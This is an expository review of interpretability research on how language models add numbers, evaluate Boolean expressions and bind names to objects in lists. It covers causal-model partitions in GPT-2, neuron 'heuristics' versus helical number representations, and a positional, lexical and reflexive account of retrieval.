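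They first build an *evaluation graph* for each candidate causal model, using the graph from the clique studies but with weighted lines. The line between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the interventions match the causal model's prediction in both directions, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. The accuracy of a set of inputs is the average weight over all its pairs. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, so each graph requires 999,000 interventions.

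The assignment then works as follows:

1. For each causal model, sort the unassigned inputs from best to worst connected in that model's graph.
2. Go down the list and add each input to a set, unless doing so would take the set's accuracy below λ.
3. Assign the largest of these sets to its model, and repeat with the inputs that remain.

Inputs that no set can take go to the trivial model.

Here is an invented example with five inputs, A to E, two causal models and λ = 0.9.

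| Pair | Weight for XY | Weight for Z |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0 |
| A–C | 1 | 0 |
| B–C | 1 | 0 |
| C–D | 0.5 | 1 |
| C–E | 0 | 0.5 |
| D–E | 0 | 1 |
| A–D, A–E, B–D, B–E | 0 | 0 |

In the graph for XY, C is the best connected input, followed by A and B. These three form a set with an accuracy of 1. Adding D would give 3.5 successes over 6 pairs, or 0.58, and adding E would give 0.5, so the procedure skips both. In the graph for Z, the procedure starts with D and can add C, but adding E would lower the accuracy to 2.5/3, or 0.83. XY has the larger set, so the procedure assigns A, B and C to XY. The remaining inputs, D and E, are connected with a weight of 1 in the graph for Z, so it assigns them to Z. The combined model covers all five inputs with perfect accuracy.

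A greedy procedure like this one doesn't always find the best division. If λ is 0.5, the procedure also assigns D to XY, since 0.58 now meets the accuracy requirement. That leaves E with no partner, so it is assigned to the trivial model, and the strength falls to 0.8 even though the requirement is looser.

### Results for addition and Boolean logic

Pîslar and colleagues applied the procedure to layer 7 of the addition network, with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. At the high thresholds, combining XY with X or Y covered more inputs than any of these models alone. The same was true of Z combined with YZ or with XZ. Combining all the candidates covered the most inputs. At 0.8, the combined models had no advantage over the individual ones.

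The second task was to work out whether a logical expression is true. The expressions have the form

OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y))

where X and Y are true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP either negates what follows or leaves it alone. This gives 2⁶ = 64 inputs. A direct solution applies OP₂ to X, which gives X′, and OP₃ to Y, which gives Y′. It then combines the two with B and applies OP₁ last. Another solution applies OP₁ earlier, using De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (not X and Y)" into "X or not Y". Its first intermediate value is V = OP₁(OP₂(X)).

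Pîslar and colleagues again tested causal models with one intermediate variable each, this time at layer 10, where the models' scores begin to differ. No single model in their first comparison covered more than 50% of the inputs at full accuracy, while combining X′ with either X or OP₂ covered 75%. The best combination they report, OP₂ with V, covered 88% at full accuracy, while each model alone covered less than half.

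At a threshold of 0.8, every model covered all 64 inputs, whether combined or not. Each model's average over all the inputs was already at least 0.8, so partitioning the inputs could not increase coverage. An average of 0.8 is also lenient. If a causal model is right about every intervention within a set of inputs, we can add inputs on which every intervention fails until they make up about 11% of the set, and the average will still be 0.8.

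### What a place with no effect would score

The baseline for the Boolean figures is 75%, the accuracy that the same procedure would report for a place with no influence on the output. In the causal model whose variable is X, the base and source have the same X in half of the interventions, so the output should not change. When they differ, X matters only half the time, because "X or true" is true whatever X is. The model therefore predicts no change in three quarters of the interventions, and a place with no effect would match it in those cases. The baseline is the same for OP₂, X′ and V.

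The greedy procedure would also find perfect regions using places in the network that have no effect on the output. The value of X makes no difference to the answer on 32 of the 64 inputs. Interventions among these inputs should never change the output, so intervening at a place with no effect always gives the correct result, and the procedure assigns these 50% of the inputs to the first causal model. X does matter on the other 32 inputs, but 16 of them have the same X′. Swapping X′ among those 16 should also change nothing, so the procedure can assign them to the second causal model using another place with no effect. In total, it assigns 48 inputs, or 75%.

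The 50% limit for individual models and the 75% for the first combinations are thus exactly what two places with no effect would produce. But each model's accuracy over all inputs was at least 80%, rather than the 75% that such places would give, so these limits don't show that the places in GPT-2 had no effect. OP₂ with V also covers 56 inputs, 8 more than two places with no effect could reach. Still, much of the apparent gain from combining could come from interventions that were never supposed to change the output. Unlike the clique study of 2020, the greedy procedure doesn't require a region to include interventions that do change it.

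In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured similar baselines in another yes-or-no task. They asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price fell within a stated range. When they replaced the directions from their search with random ones, accuracy was about 50% to 60%, depending on the causal model. In an untrained network of the same design, their search found places that scored up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. Those places scored 0% when the prompts were changed, while the ones found in Alpaca stayed accurate.

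A high score inside a region can be just as uninformative when there are more than two answers. Li and colleagues looked for the place where Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, represents the language people speak in a city. The place they tested had an accuracy of 14.3% overall, but the procedure found a region of English-speaking cities and a region of Spanish-speaking cities where it had about 98%. Copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer as "English", so a place with no effect on the answer would also pass that test. They conclude that the place separates a few large language groups and does not represent language in general.

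The addition results are much safer in this respect. Changing X always changes the total, and two random inputs have the same X only 10% of the time. A place with no effect could fit the X model perfectly on a region of at most 100 inputs, or 10%.

### Scoring a partition on the interventions that chose it

Pîslar and colleagues use the same evaluation graph to choose a region and to score it. They also trained the alignments on interventions from the same pool. For addition, they used 256,000 training pairs out of 1,000,000 possible ordered pairs, including pairs of an input with itself. For Boolean logic, they used 4,096, equal to the number of possible pairs. A region's accuracy is therefore measured on interventions that the method could already have fitted.

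Chance still can't explain a perfect region of several hundred inputs. If a random 70% of the lines in a graph of 1,000 points had a weight of 1 and the rest had 0, the largest perfect set would probably have fewer than 30 points. Small differences in strength between two causal models could more easily be due to chance, especially at thresholds below 1, where the procedure has more freedom in choosing inputs.

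Searching for an alignment already gives researchers some freedom to make an algorithm fit a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complex. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this extreme by allowing only rotations, but they gain additional freedom by choosing the inputs on which each model has to work.

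The scores also leave out interventions between regions, because a region's score counts only pairs in which both inputs belong to it. In the toy graph above, XY alone has an accuracy of 35% over the ten pairs, and Z alone has 25%. The combined model gets 100%, but only on four pairs, because the other six have one input in each region. For the partition that divides inputs by the size of X, about 66% of pairs would go unscored.

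The definition doesn't always give a prediction for these pairs. If the source has an X of 5, its P_XY is ∅, and an output of ∅ + 4 has no meaning. The definition does give a testable prediction for P_YZ. The output for the base (2, 5, 4) depends on P_XY and Z but not on P_YZ, so copying P_YZ from an input with an X of 5 should leave the answer at 11. If the answer changed, the network would be using y + z in a region where the combined model doesn't use it. A change is possible because Pîslar and colleagues learned each alignment separately, and the places for P_XY and P_YZ may overlap.

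### Regions without a rule

The procedure returns lists of inputs, but Pîslar and colleagues don't state a property that the inputs in each list share, so they offer a partition without a switching condition. A reader who wants to know how the network will handle (7, 2, 9) has to find that input in the lists, which may be as long as a full record of the behaviour they are meant to summarise.

Without a rule for assigning inputs to regions, it is also hard to test the partition on new inputs. Li and colleagues address this by training classifiers to predict an input's region. In their logic task with "(A and B) or C", they used 80% of the inputs for training and the rest for testing. One classifier received the truth values of A, B and C. Another received features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components. Both could predict the regions of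 new inputs, and their predictions largely agreed. This supports the simple rule that "A and B" determines the region.

Researchers could run the same check on the 1,000 addition inputs, along with the interventions between regions that Li and colleagues used. A simple classifier given only X, Y and Z could show whether the regions depend on the size of a number, the size of a sum, or something with no short description.

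### Rival algorithms or stages of one

Even a clean rule for assigning inputs to models would not show that GPT-2 uses several algorithms for addition, because some of the candidate models could describe different stages of the same algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues describe the candidates as states that the network might be in at a given layer. A network that adds X and Y first and then Z should fit the X model at first, then XY, and finally only the trivial model. If it finished the first addition by layer 6 on some inputs and by layer 8 on others, then at layer 7 the first group would fit XY but no longer X, while the second would still fit X. A partition at that layer would separate the two groups, although the network adds in the same order on every input.

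Some candidates can be true of the same input at the same layer. If the network has added X and Y but still holds Z separately, both XY and Z are correct. The candidates that conflict are XY, YZ and XZ, which differ in which two numbers the network adds first. The smaller combinations in the addition results each pair a single number with a sum that includes it, such as Z with YZ, so they combine an earlier stage with a later one. The combination of all candidates includes the conflicting ones, but the earlier stages also contribute to its strength, so that strength is not evidence that the order of addition varies.

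The trivial model fits even in the first layers, where the network still holds the three numbers separately, because a place that contains X, Y and Z side by side passes the same test as a place that contains their total. In both cases, copying the contents from the source input produces the source's answer. Similarly, a place that contains X and Y side by side can pass the test for X + Y. To show that the network has already added them, a researcher also has to show that X and Y can no longer be changed separately.

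The Boolean candidates have a similar problem. OP₂ is part of the input, while the De Morgan solution computes V from it, so the combination that covers 88% of inputs also combines an earlier stage with a later one. For half of the inputs, OP₁ leaves the expression unchanged, so V equals X′ and the De Morgan solution is the same calculation as the direct one.

To add three numbers, Llama-3-8B, a larger model, doesn't need to add the first two at the second number's token and pass the result on, which is what the explanation for XY's lead might suggest GPT-2 does. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama on these sums without fine-tuning it for the task. The experiment prevented the tokens from sharing information about the particular numbers for nearly the first half of the layers, then let the last token read from the others for two layers and do the rest alone. The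 restricted network still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the sums that the full network gets right. It could still add the first two numbers before the third, but at the last token. Pîslar and colleagues searched all six tokens of GPT-2 together, so their results don't show where in the prompt a partial sum would be.

Repeating the partition at every layer would help show whether the causal models describe stages of one algorithm or different algorithms. If inputs that fit X at layer 7 fit XY a layer or two later, and nearly all inputs eventually go through XY, the regions reflect how far the computation has progressed on each input. If one group of inputs goes through XY and another through YZ, and interventions confirm that the network has merged those pairs of numbers, then GPT-2 adds the numbers in different orders on different inputs.

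## Arithmetic in pretrained language models: many rules for ranges of numbers

Pîslar and colleagues divided 1,000 sums among at most seven causal models. Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text seem to need a much finer division. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the arithmetic of four such models to thousands of neurons, each of which responds to its own pattern of numbers and makes some answers slightly more likely. They call this a "bag of heuristics". However, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and concluded that they add using one general procedure.

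### From a whole network to 3,200 neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, without fine-tuning them. Each prompt is a problem such as "226-68=", with two operands from 0 to 300 and an answer that fits into one token. They kept only the problems that the model answers correctly. For addition, that is 97% of problems for Llama3-8B but 23% for GPT-J, so their account of addition in GPT-J leaves out most of the problems.

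The researchers found the arithmetic circuit with interchange interventions on one component at a time. For example, they replaced a component's output on 226 − 68 with its output on 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer moved from 158 towards 38. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, the equals sign. The MLP layers, blocks of neurons that process each token separately, then produce the answer there from layer 16 onwards. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, circuit faithfulness was 0.96, averaged over the four basic operations.

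Most neurons in those layers were unnecessary. Faithfulness stayed high with 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5%, or 3,200 in total for each operation. There are 90,601 possible addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 300, so the network can't be using a separate neuron for each one.

If we ignore what neurons pass on to later layers, their combined effect on an answer c is a sum:

logit(c) ≈ Σ_n h_n(a, b) × v_n(c)

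Here h_n(a, b) is the activity of neuron n when the operands are a and b, and v_n(c) is a fixed number, the amount that one unit of this activity adds to the logit of c. Nikankin and colleagues plotted h_n for every pair of operands and sorted the patterns into a few kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
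| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal operands | The two operands are the same |
| Several results | The answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) |

Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of plausible answers, while others prepare information for later layers. One neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave remainder 2 when divided by 5. Its output describes an operand rather than the sum, since nine of the ten number tokens it favours most end in 2.

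An automatic procedure matches neurons to rules. If k problems satisfy a rule, the procedure takes the k problems on which the neuron is most active and calculates the share that satisfy the rule. (For rules about the result, it first multiplies the activity by what the neuron adds to the correct answer's logit.) The neuron matches the rule if this share is at least 60%, and it can match several rules. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons implement at least one rule.

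The 60% standard is much stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. About 1% of sums end in 64, so a neuron that reaches 60% on the rule "the sum ends in 64" is highly selective. But half of all operands are even, so a neuron with no preference would score about 50% on the rule "the first operand is even", and a slight preference would raise its score to 60%.

### One sum, five rules

The sum 122 + 142 = 264 shows how such rules can combine. Two of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list for addition, both in layer 31 of Llama3-8B, match three rules that apply here: the result lies between 240 and 270, it lies between 250 and 300, and its tens digit is 6. Two remainder rules of the kind in their catalogue also apply, since 264 is even and leaves remainder 4 after division by 5. Suppose that each rule adds 1 to the logit of every answer that satisfies it:

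| Answer | 240 to 270 | 250 to 300 | Tens digit 6 | Even | Remainder 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 262 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 269 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 274 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 164 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each rule on its own leaves dozens of candidates, but only 264 satisfies all five. Without the rule for even numbers, 269 would also fit. Without the rule for 250 to 300, 264 would still be the only answer, because the other rules already exclude every number outside that range. Real neurons differ in strength and respond in degrees, so this example simplifies the mechanism.

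The same unevenness appeared when Nikankin and colleagues deleted rules from the network by setting all the neurons for one rule, such as "the first operand is even", to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the deleted rule covers, and by less on other problems. The researchers think accuracy didn't fall further because other rules still supported the right answer and because some neurons had responded to only some of the problems that their rule covers.

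In a second experiment, they took one problem at a time, worked out which rules it satisfies, and deleted the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons belonging to other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training from step 23,000 to the end.

Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but slightly less total support for the correct answer. Its errors therefore don't seem to come from having too few rules that cover a problem.

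### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how a network represents a number, before asking what individual neurons do. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, they found that the internal state for a number a between 0 and 99 is close to a fixed linear combination of nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The period T is the number of steps it takes to go once round a circle. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on the circle with period 100, position gives a number's approximate size. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

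To check that GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and then inserted the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the network's real state for the right number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

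In their account of GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. They identify this process as the clock algorithm from modular addition, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. That step distinguishes the clock from other algorithms, since small networks can put a + b on a circle without multiplication. The evidence for a shared representation is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the clock.

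A simple version of the last stage predicts which mistakes such a network should make. If each circle contributes equally, the score of an answer c to a sum s is

score(c) = Σ_T cos(2π(c − s)/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For 36 + 59, the right answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score only 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because adding or subtracting 10 leaves the position on three of the four circles unchanged. (195 would tie with 95, so the straight-line part of the helix has to separate them.) When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%.

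When an answer is 10 too low, Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the error to the conversion into logits. Failing to carry a 1 would also cause this error, but then it should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they found no significant sign of that.

### Approximate size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Instead of single neurons, they studied features, which are units in a substitute network that they trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. A feature often responds to something recognisable. They mapped which features influence which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by suppressing features in the real model.

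For 36 + 59, the researchers found two parallel paths in Claude. One estimates the sum. In this path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. There, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Any estimate from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105, so a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine the answer without carrying a 1. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach.

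The feature for 6 plus 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. A network would need many such entries if each unit adds one quantity from each operand and becomes active above a threshold. If such a unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those two pairs together have the same total input as the first two. The unit can therefore detect a single pair of digits, but it can't detect all ten ordered pairs whose sum ends in 5 without also responding to other pairs.

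Each entry also applies outside written sums. The feature for 6 plus 9 is active when Claude predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published cases are successes.

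### Rules as the tops of waves

Many of the rules could be pieces of the helix. Suppose a neuron receives the wave cos(2π(s − 4)/5), where s is the sum. The wave is 1 when s has remainder 4 after division by 5, 0.31 when the remainder is 0 or 3, and −0.81 otherwise. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.5, it responds exactly when the remainder is 4. A rule for a range can arise the same way, because cos(2π(s − 165)/100) is above 0.58 for sums from 150 to 180. It is also above 0.58 from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280, but the straight-line part of the helix can exclude those ranges.

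Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the input a neuron in GPT-J receives before its threshold is applied, and Nikankin and colleagues classified the neuron's activity afterwards. The two paths in Claude are consistent with this account, with a long wave for approximate size and short waves for the last digit.

A well-studied case of such a double description involves how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line of text, rather than how it adds. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found ten features that are each active over a range of character counts. Together, the features trace a continuous curve through a six-dimensional space, and either the features or the curve can describe how the model represents the count. Gurnee and colleagues add that describing a network as many small features makes the explanation more complex, which they call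 a "complexity tax". Researchers can reduce this complexity if they find a curve that describes the same features.

But some rules don't fit the helix as Kantamneni and Tegmark define it. One of Llama3-8B's subtraction neurons responds to results divisible by 8 and favours answers such as 96, 192, 288 and 384. A wave with period 8 could produce this, but their helix doesn't include that period. They found that the helix for a + b explains less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they suggest the clock could be one method in an ensemble.

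The disagreement is over whether the neurons share a procedure or are a collection of separately memorised rules. Deleting neurons can't settle this, because a neuron that responds to the top of a wave matters most for the sums near that top, just as a neuron with a rule for that range would. A better test would be to replace each neuron's output with a fitted approximation. A researcher could fit each neuron twice on half of the sums, once with an on-or-off rule and once with waves of a few shared periods, using the same number of adjustable values for both. The network's accuracy on the other half after each replacement would show which description better captures what the neurons do.

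Kantamneni and Tegmark did part of this by replacing the inputs to 4,587 important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, with fitted waves. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it has with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues deleted neurons but did not replace them with rules, so there is no comparable figure for the rules.

### Adding on several circles at once

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to joining the two levels. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The network first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of its state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the network never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases (counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct).

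Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Deleting them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Deleting all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers.

Individually, these neurons look like heuristics. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, one of them multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting point is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number to add leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. Only 1 in 25 combinations of remainders satisfies both conditions. Llama's neurons can multiply signals because their design includes a multiplication, so the constraint on simple threshold units does not apply to them.

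The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All neurons in a group write to the same circle, and their outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer's position on that circle. Separately memorised rules would not require this arrangement, so it is the best evidence so far for a shared procedure.

It also helps explain what a single rule contributes. Deleting the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Dropping the circle with period 2 from the equal-weight formula has the same effect. 95's lead over 94 shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88, while its lead over 85 stays at 0.19.

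Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the network's answer by moving its state along them. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where much of the team works, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete. In addition, all 28 neurons respond to both operands in both of their signals for ordinary sums, so the neat division of roles in the month questions does not carry over.

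Both accounts could be partly right if different layers do different work. Nikankin and colleagues list neurons for operands in layers 16 and 17, and neurons for ranges and digits of the sum in layer 31. If Llama has largely worked out the sum by layer 18, a late neuron for "240 to 270" only helps turn that sum into a token. A researcher could test this with an interchange intervention, replacing the state after layer 18 in 122 + 142 with the state from 60 + 204, which has the same sum. If the late neurons depend only on the result, their activity should stay the same.

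In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the classification from 2024 to three Llama models and found a core of neurons that follow the same kinds of rule in written sums, word problems and Python code. When a model failed in one format, they inserted these neurons' activity from a format in which it had succeeded, which corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that the formats share neurons, but it doesn't favour rules over circles as an explanation of the arithmetic, because the inserted activity comes from layers where the answer may already be present.

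The method could also differ from network to network. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models trained on addition from scratch develop circular representations when a sum takes up several tokens, because they then have to add modulo 1,000. When the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and the representation that develops depends on the optimiser used in training. The 2024 and 2025 studies of Llama, Pythia and GPT-J all used single-token answers. Longer numbers involve other mechanisms. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence for separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and for errors in ten-digit sums that arise when noise pushes a carry over a digit boundary.

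### A switching condition for every neuron

In the formula for the logits, h_n(a, b) is both the weight of neuron n and its switching condition. The network is a mixture because many neurons contribute to each sum, but a neuron acts almost like a switch if it is inactive outside its region. The regions overlap heavily, and 264 lies in at least five of them. If every neuron responded to only one sum, the description would be a lookup table.

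The conditions are unusually easy to find in arithmetic because a researcher can run all the sums, plot one neuron's activity and read the condition off the plot. By contrast, Pîslar and colleagues had to search for regions in GPT-2 and found lists of inputs that had no stated property in common. The right label for a condition is less certain. Nikankin and colleagues chose the kinds of rule by eye, and their procedure allows only certain intervals, so it would label a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 as "100 to 200".

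A list of 3,200 conditions is also a long explanation of how to add two numbers. The explanation is shorter for the neurons that build the sum when they share periods, as in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Shared periods have so far been less useful for describing the neurons that convert the sum into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the effects of these neurons on GPT-J's logits repeat at regular intervals, but that simple trigonometric functions do not describe them well.

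## Retrieving paired names and objects: three mechanisms weighted by position

Looking up a fact in the prompt requires far fewer conditions than arithmetic in language models, which seems to need thousands, one for each neuron. A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" has to keep track of which name goes with which food, which researchers call binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied binding in lists of up to 20 such groups and found that models combine three mechanisms, whose weights depend on the relevant group's position in the list and the answer's position within its group.

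### Three ways to find the answer

Each mechanism is a causal model with one intermediate variable, which represents the information the network holds at the last token of the prompt just before it retrieves the answer.

With the *positional* mechanism, the network holds the number of the group that contains "pie", which is the second, and returns the name from that group. With the *lexical* mechanism, it holds the word "pie" from the question and returns whatever the list pairs with that word. With the *reflexive* mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer and follows it back to the word "Ann" in the list.

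These models need something like the reflexive mechanism because each token can take in information only from earlier tokens. In "Ann loves pie", the token "pie" can carry the label "Ann", but not the reverse. To answer "What does Ann love?", the network can search for the token labelled "Ann" and find "pie". The same kind of search fails for "Who loves pie?" because no name has the label "pie". The network can instead go back to "pie" in the list, pick up a pointer to "Ann" there, and follow it.

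Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, by blocking attention between particular tokens. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to the same word in the list (and the token after it) in layers 8 to 12, and accuracy fell to 6%. For questions whose answer comes second, they stopped the word in the question from attending to any item in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. The network therefore has to get the pointer from the list, but it can get the lexical signal from the question.

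### One intervention, four possible answers

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs for which an interchange intervention makes each mechanism predict a different output. Their example has four groups:

- Base: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

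The researcher copies the model's state at the last token from the source run into the base run. The model then looks up its answer in the base list using information from the source question.

| Mechanism | What the copied state holds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 2 | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the copied state has no effect) | Nothing relevant | tea |

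The results for Boolean logic were hard to interpret because a place with no effect would have matched most predictions. The last row removes this problem, since such a place would leave the answer as "tea", which none of the three mechanisms predicts. In a list of 20 groups, a random guess would also match any one mechanism only 5% of the time.

This result is still ambiguous because "pie" is also the correct answer to the source question. The output would be the same if the network had already looked up the answer and the copied state contained "pie" itself instead of a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced the source's answer with a word that does not occur in the base list, such as "cod". A state that contains the answer should now produce "cod", while a pointer to "cod" would have no matching word in the base list.

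Copying the state from the last layer before retrieval did not make Gemma-2-2B answer with the missing word, but copying it from one layer later did. The second result shows that the model does not simply avoid any word that isn't in its list. With the word left in the list, blocking the last token from attending to it stopped the reflexive answer at the earlier layer but not at the later one, as expected if the network has to follow a pointer at the earlier layer and already holds the answer at the later one.

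### Strong at the ends, blurred in the middle

The experiments cover nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks include recalling which box an object is in and who played which music on which instrument. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten.

In a list of 20 groups, the positional mechanism almost completely determines the answer when the copied state points to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers match none of the three mechanisms but cluster around the group the state points to. A state that points to group 10 often produces the item from group 9 or 11, so the positional signal is still present but imprecise.

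The other two mechanisms compensate, and their relative contributions depend on the target's position within its group. In tasks with three items per group, the reflexive mechanism dominates if the target comes first, and the lexical mechanism dominates if it comes last. Both contribute if the target is in the middle. This is consistent with the limits on attention, which can carry a label only from earlier tokens to later ones.

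Nikhil Prakash and colleagues had earlier found that position explains retrieval well, but their lists had only two or three groups and so almost no middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the length from 3 to 20 groups and found that position became less reliable in the middle as the list grew. To check whether this was because longer lists contain more text, they padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until all had the same number of tokens. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups.

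### A formula with 44 numbers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then turned these observations into a combined causal model, the kind that Pîslar and colleagues had used for addition, but with weights in place of separate regions. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The logit of the candidate answer in group i is

Y_i = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] × 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] × 1{i = i_R}

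The first term is a bell curve centred on group i_P, multiplied by a single weight. It raises the logit of that group most and those of its neighbours somewhat less. Its width varies with the position in a list of n groups:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The second term raises the logit of only the group that the lexical mechanism picks out, because the expression 1{i = i_L} is 1 for that group and 0 for all others. The term's weight comes from a table with one entry for each position in the list. The third term does the same for the reflexive mechanism.

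The area under a bell curve is fixed, so a wider curve is also lower. Position therefore loses influence in the middle even though w_pos stays the same. As an invented example, suppose that w_pos is 20, the lexical weight is 4 and the reflexive term is absent. If position picks out group 1 with a width of 1, and the lexical mechanism picks out group 10, then group 1 gets 94% of the probability and group 10 gets 2%. If position picks out group 10 with a width of 4, and the lexical mechanism picks out group 4, then group 10 gets 4% and group 4 gets 62%. Most of the rest goes to groups near 10.

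For a list of 20, the formula has 1 + 20 + 20 + 3 = 44 adjustable numbers. The data are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 probability distributions, one for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R, each averaged over 150 interventions. The researchers fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and used another 15% for the final test. Forty-four numbers are too few to store thousands of distributions, so a good fit means the formula has captured a real regularity. But the researchers fitted it separately for each place the target can have in its group, so a task with three items per group takes 132 numbers in total.

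### What each term contributes

The measure of fit is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for two identical distributions and 0 for two that have no outcome in common. It does not give the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task:

| Formula | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
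| All three, with a sharp positional term | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on the positional answer | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Uniform guess | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On average, the full formula scores 0.95 and position alone scores 0.44, which is below the 0.50 of a uniform guess. The 0.44 understates the role of position, because this version puts all its probability on one item and none on the items nearby. A version that spreads the probability over nearby positions in a bell curve averages 0.76, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.95 is a better estimate of what the lexical and reflexive mechanisms add.

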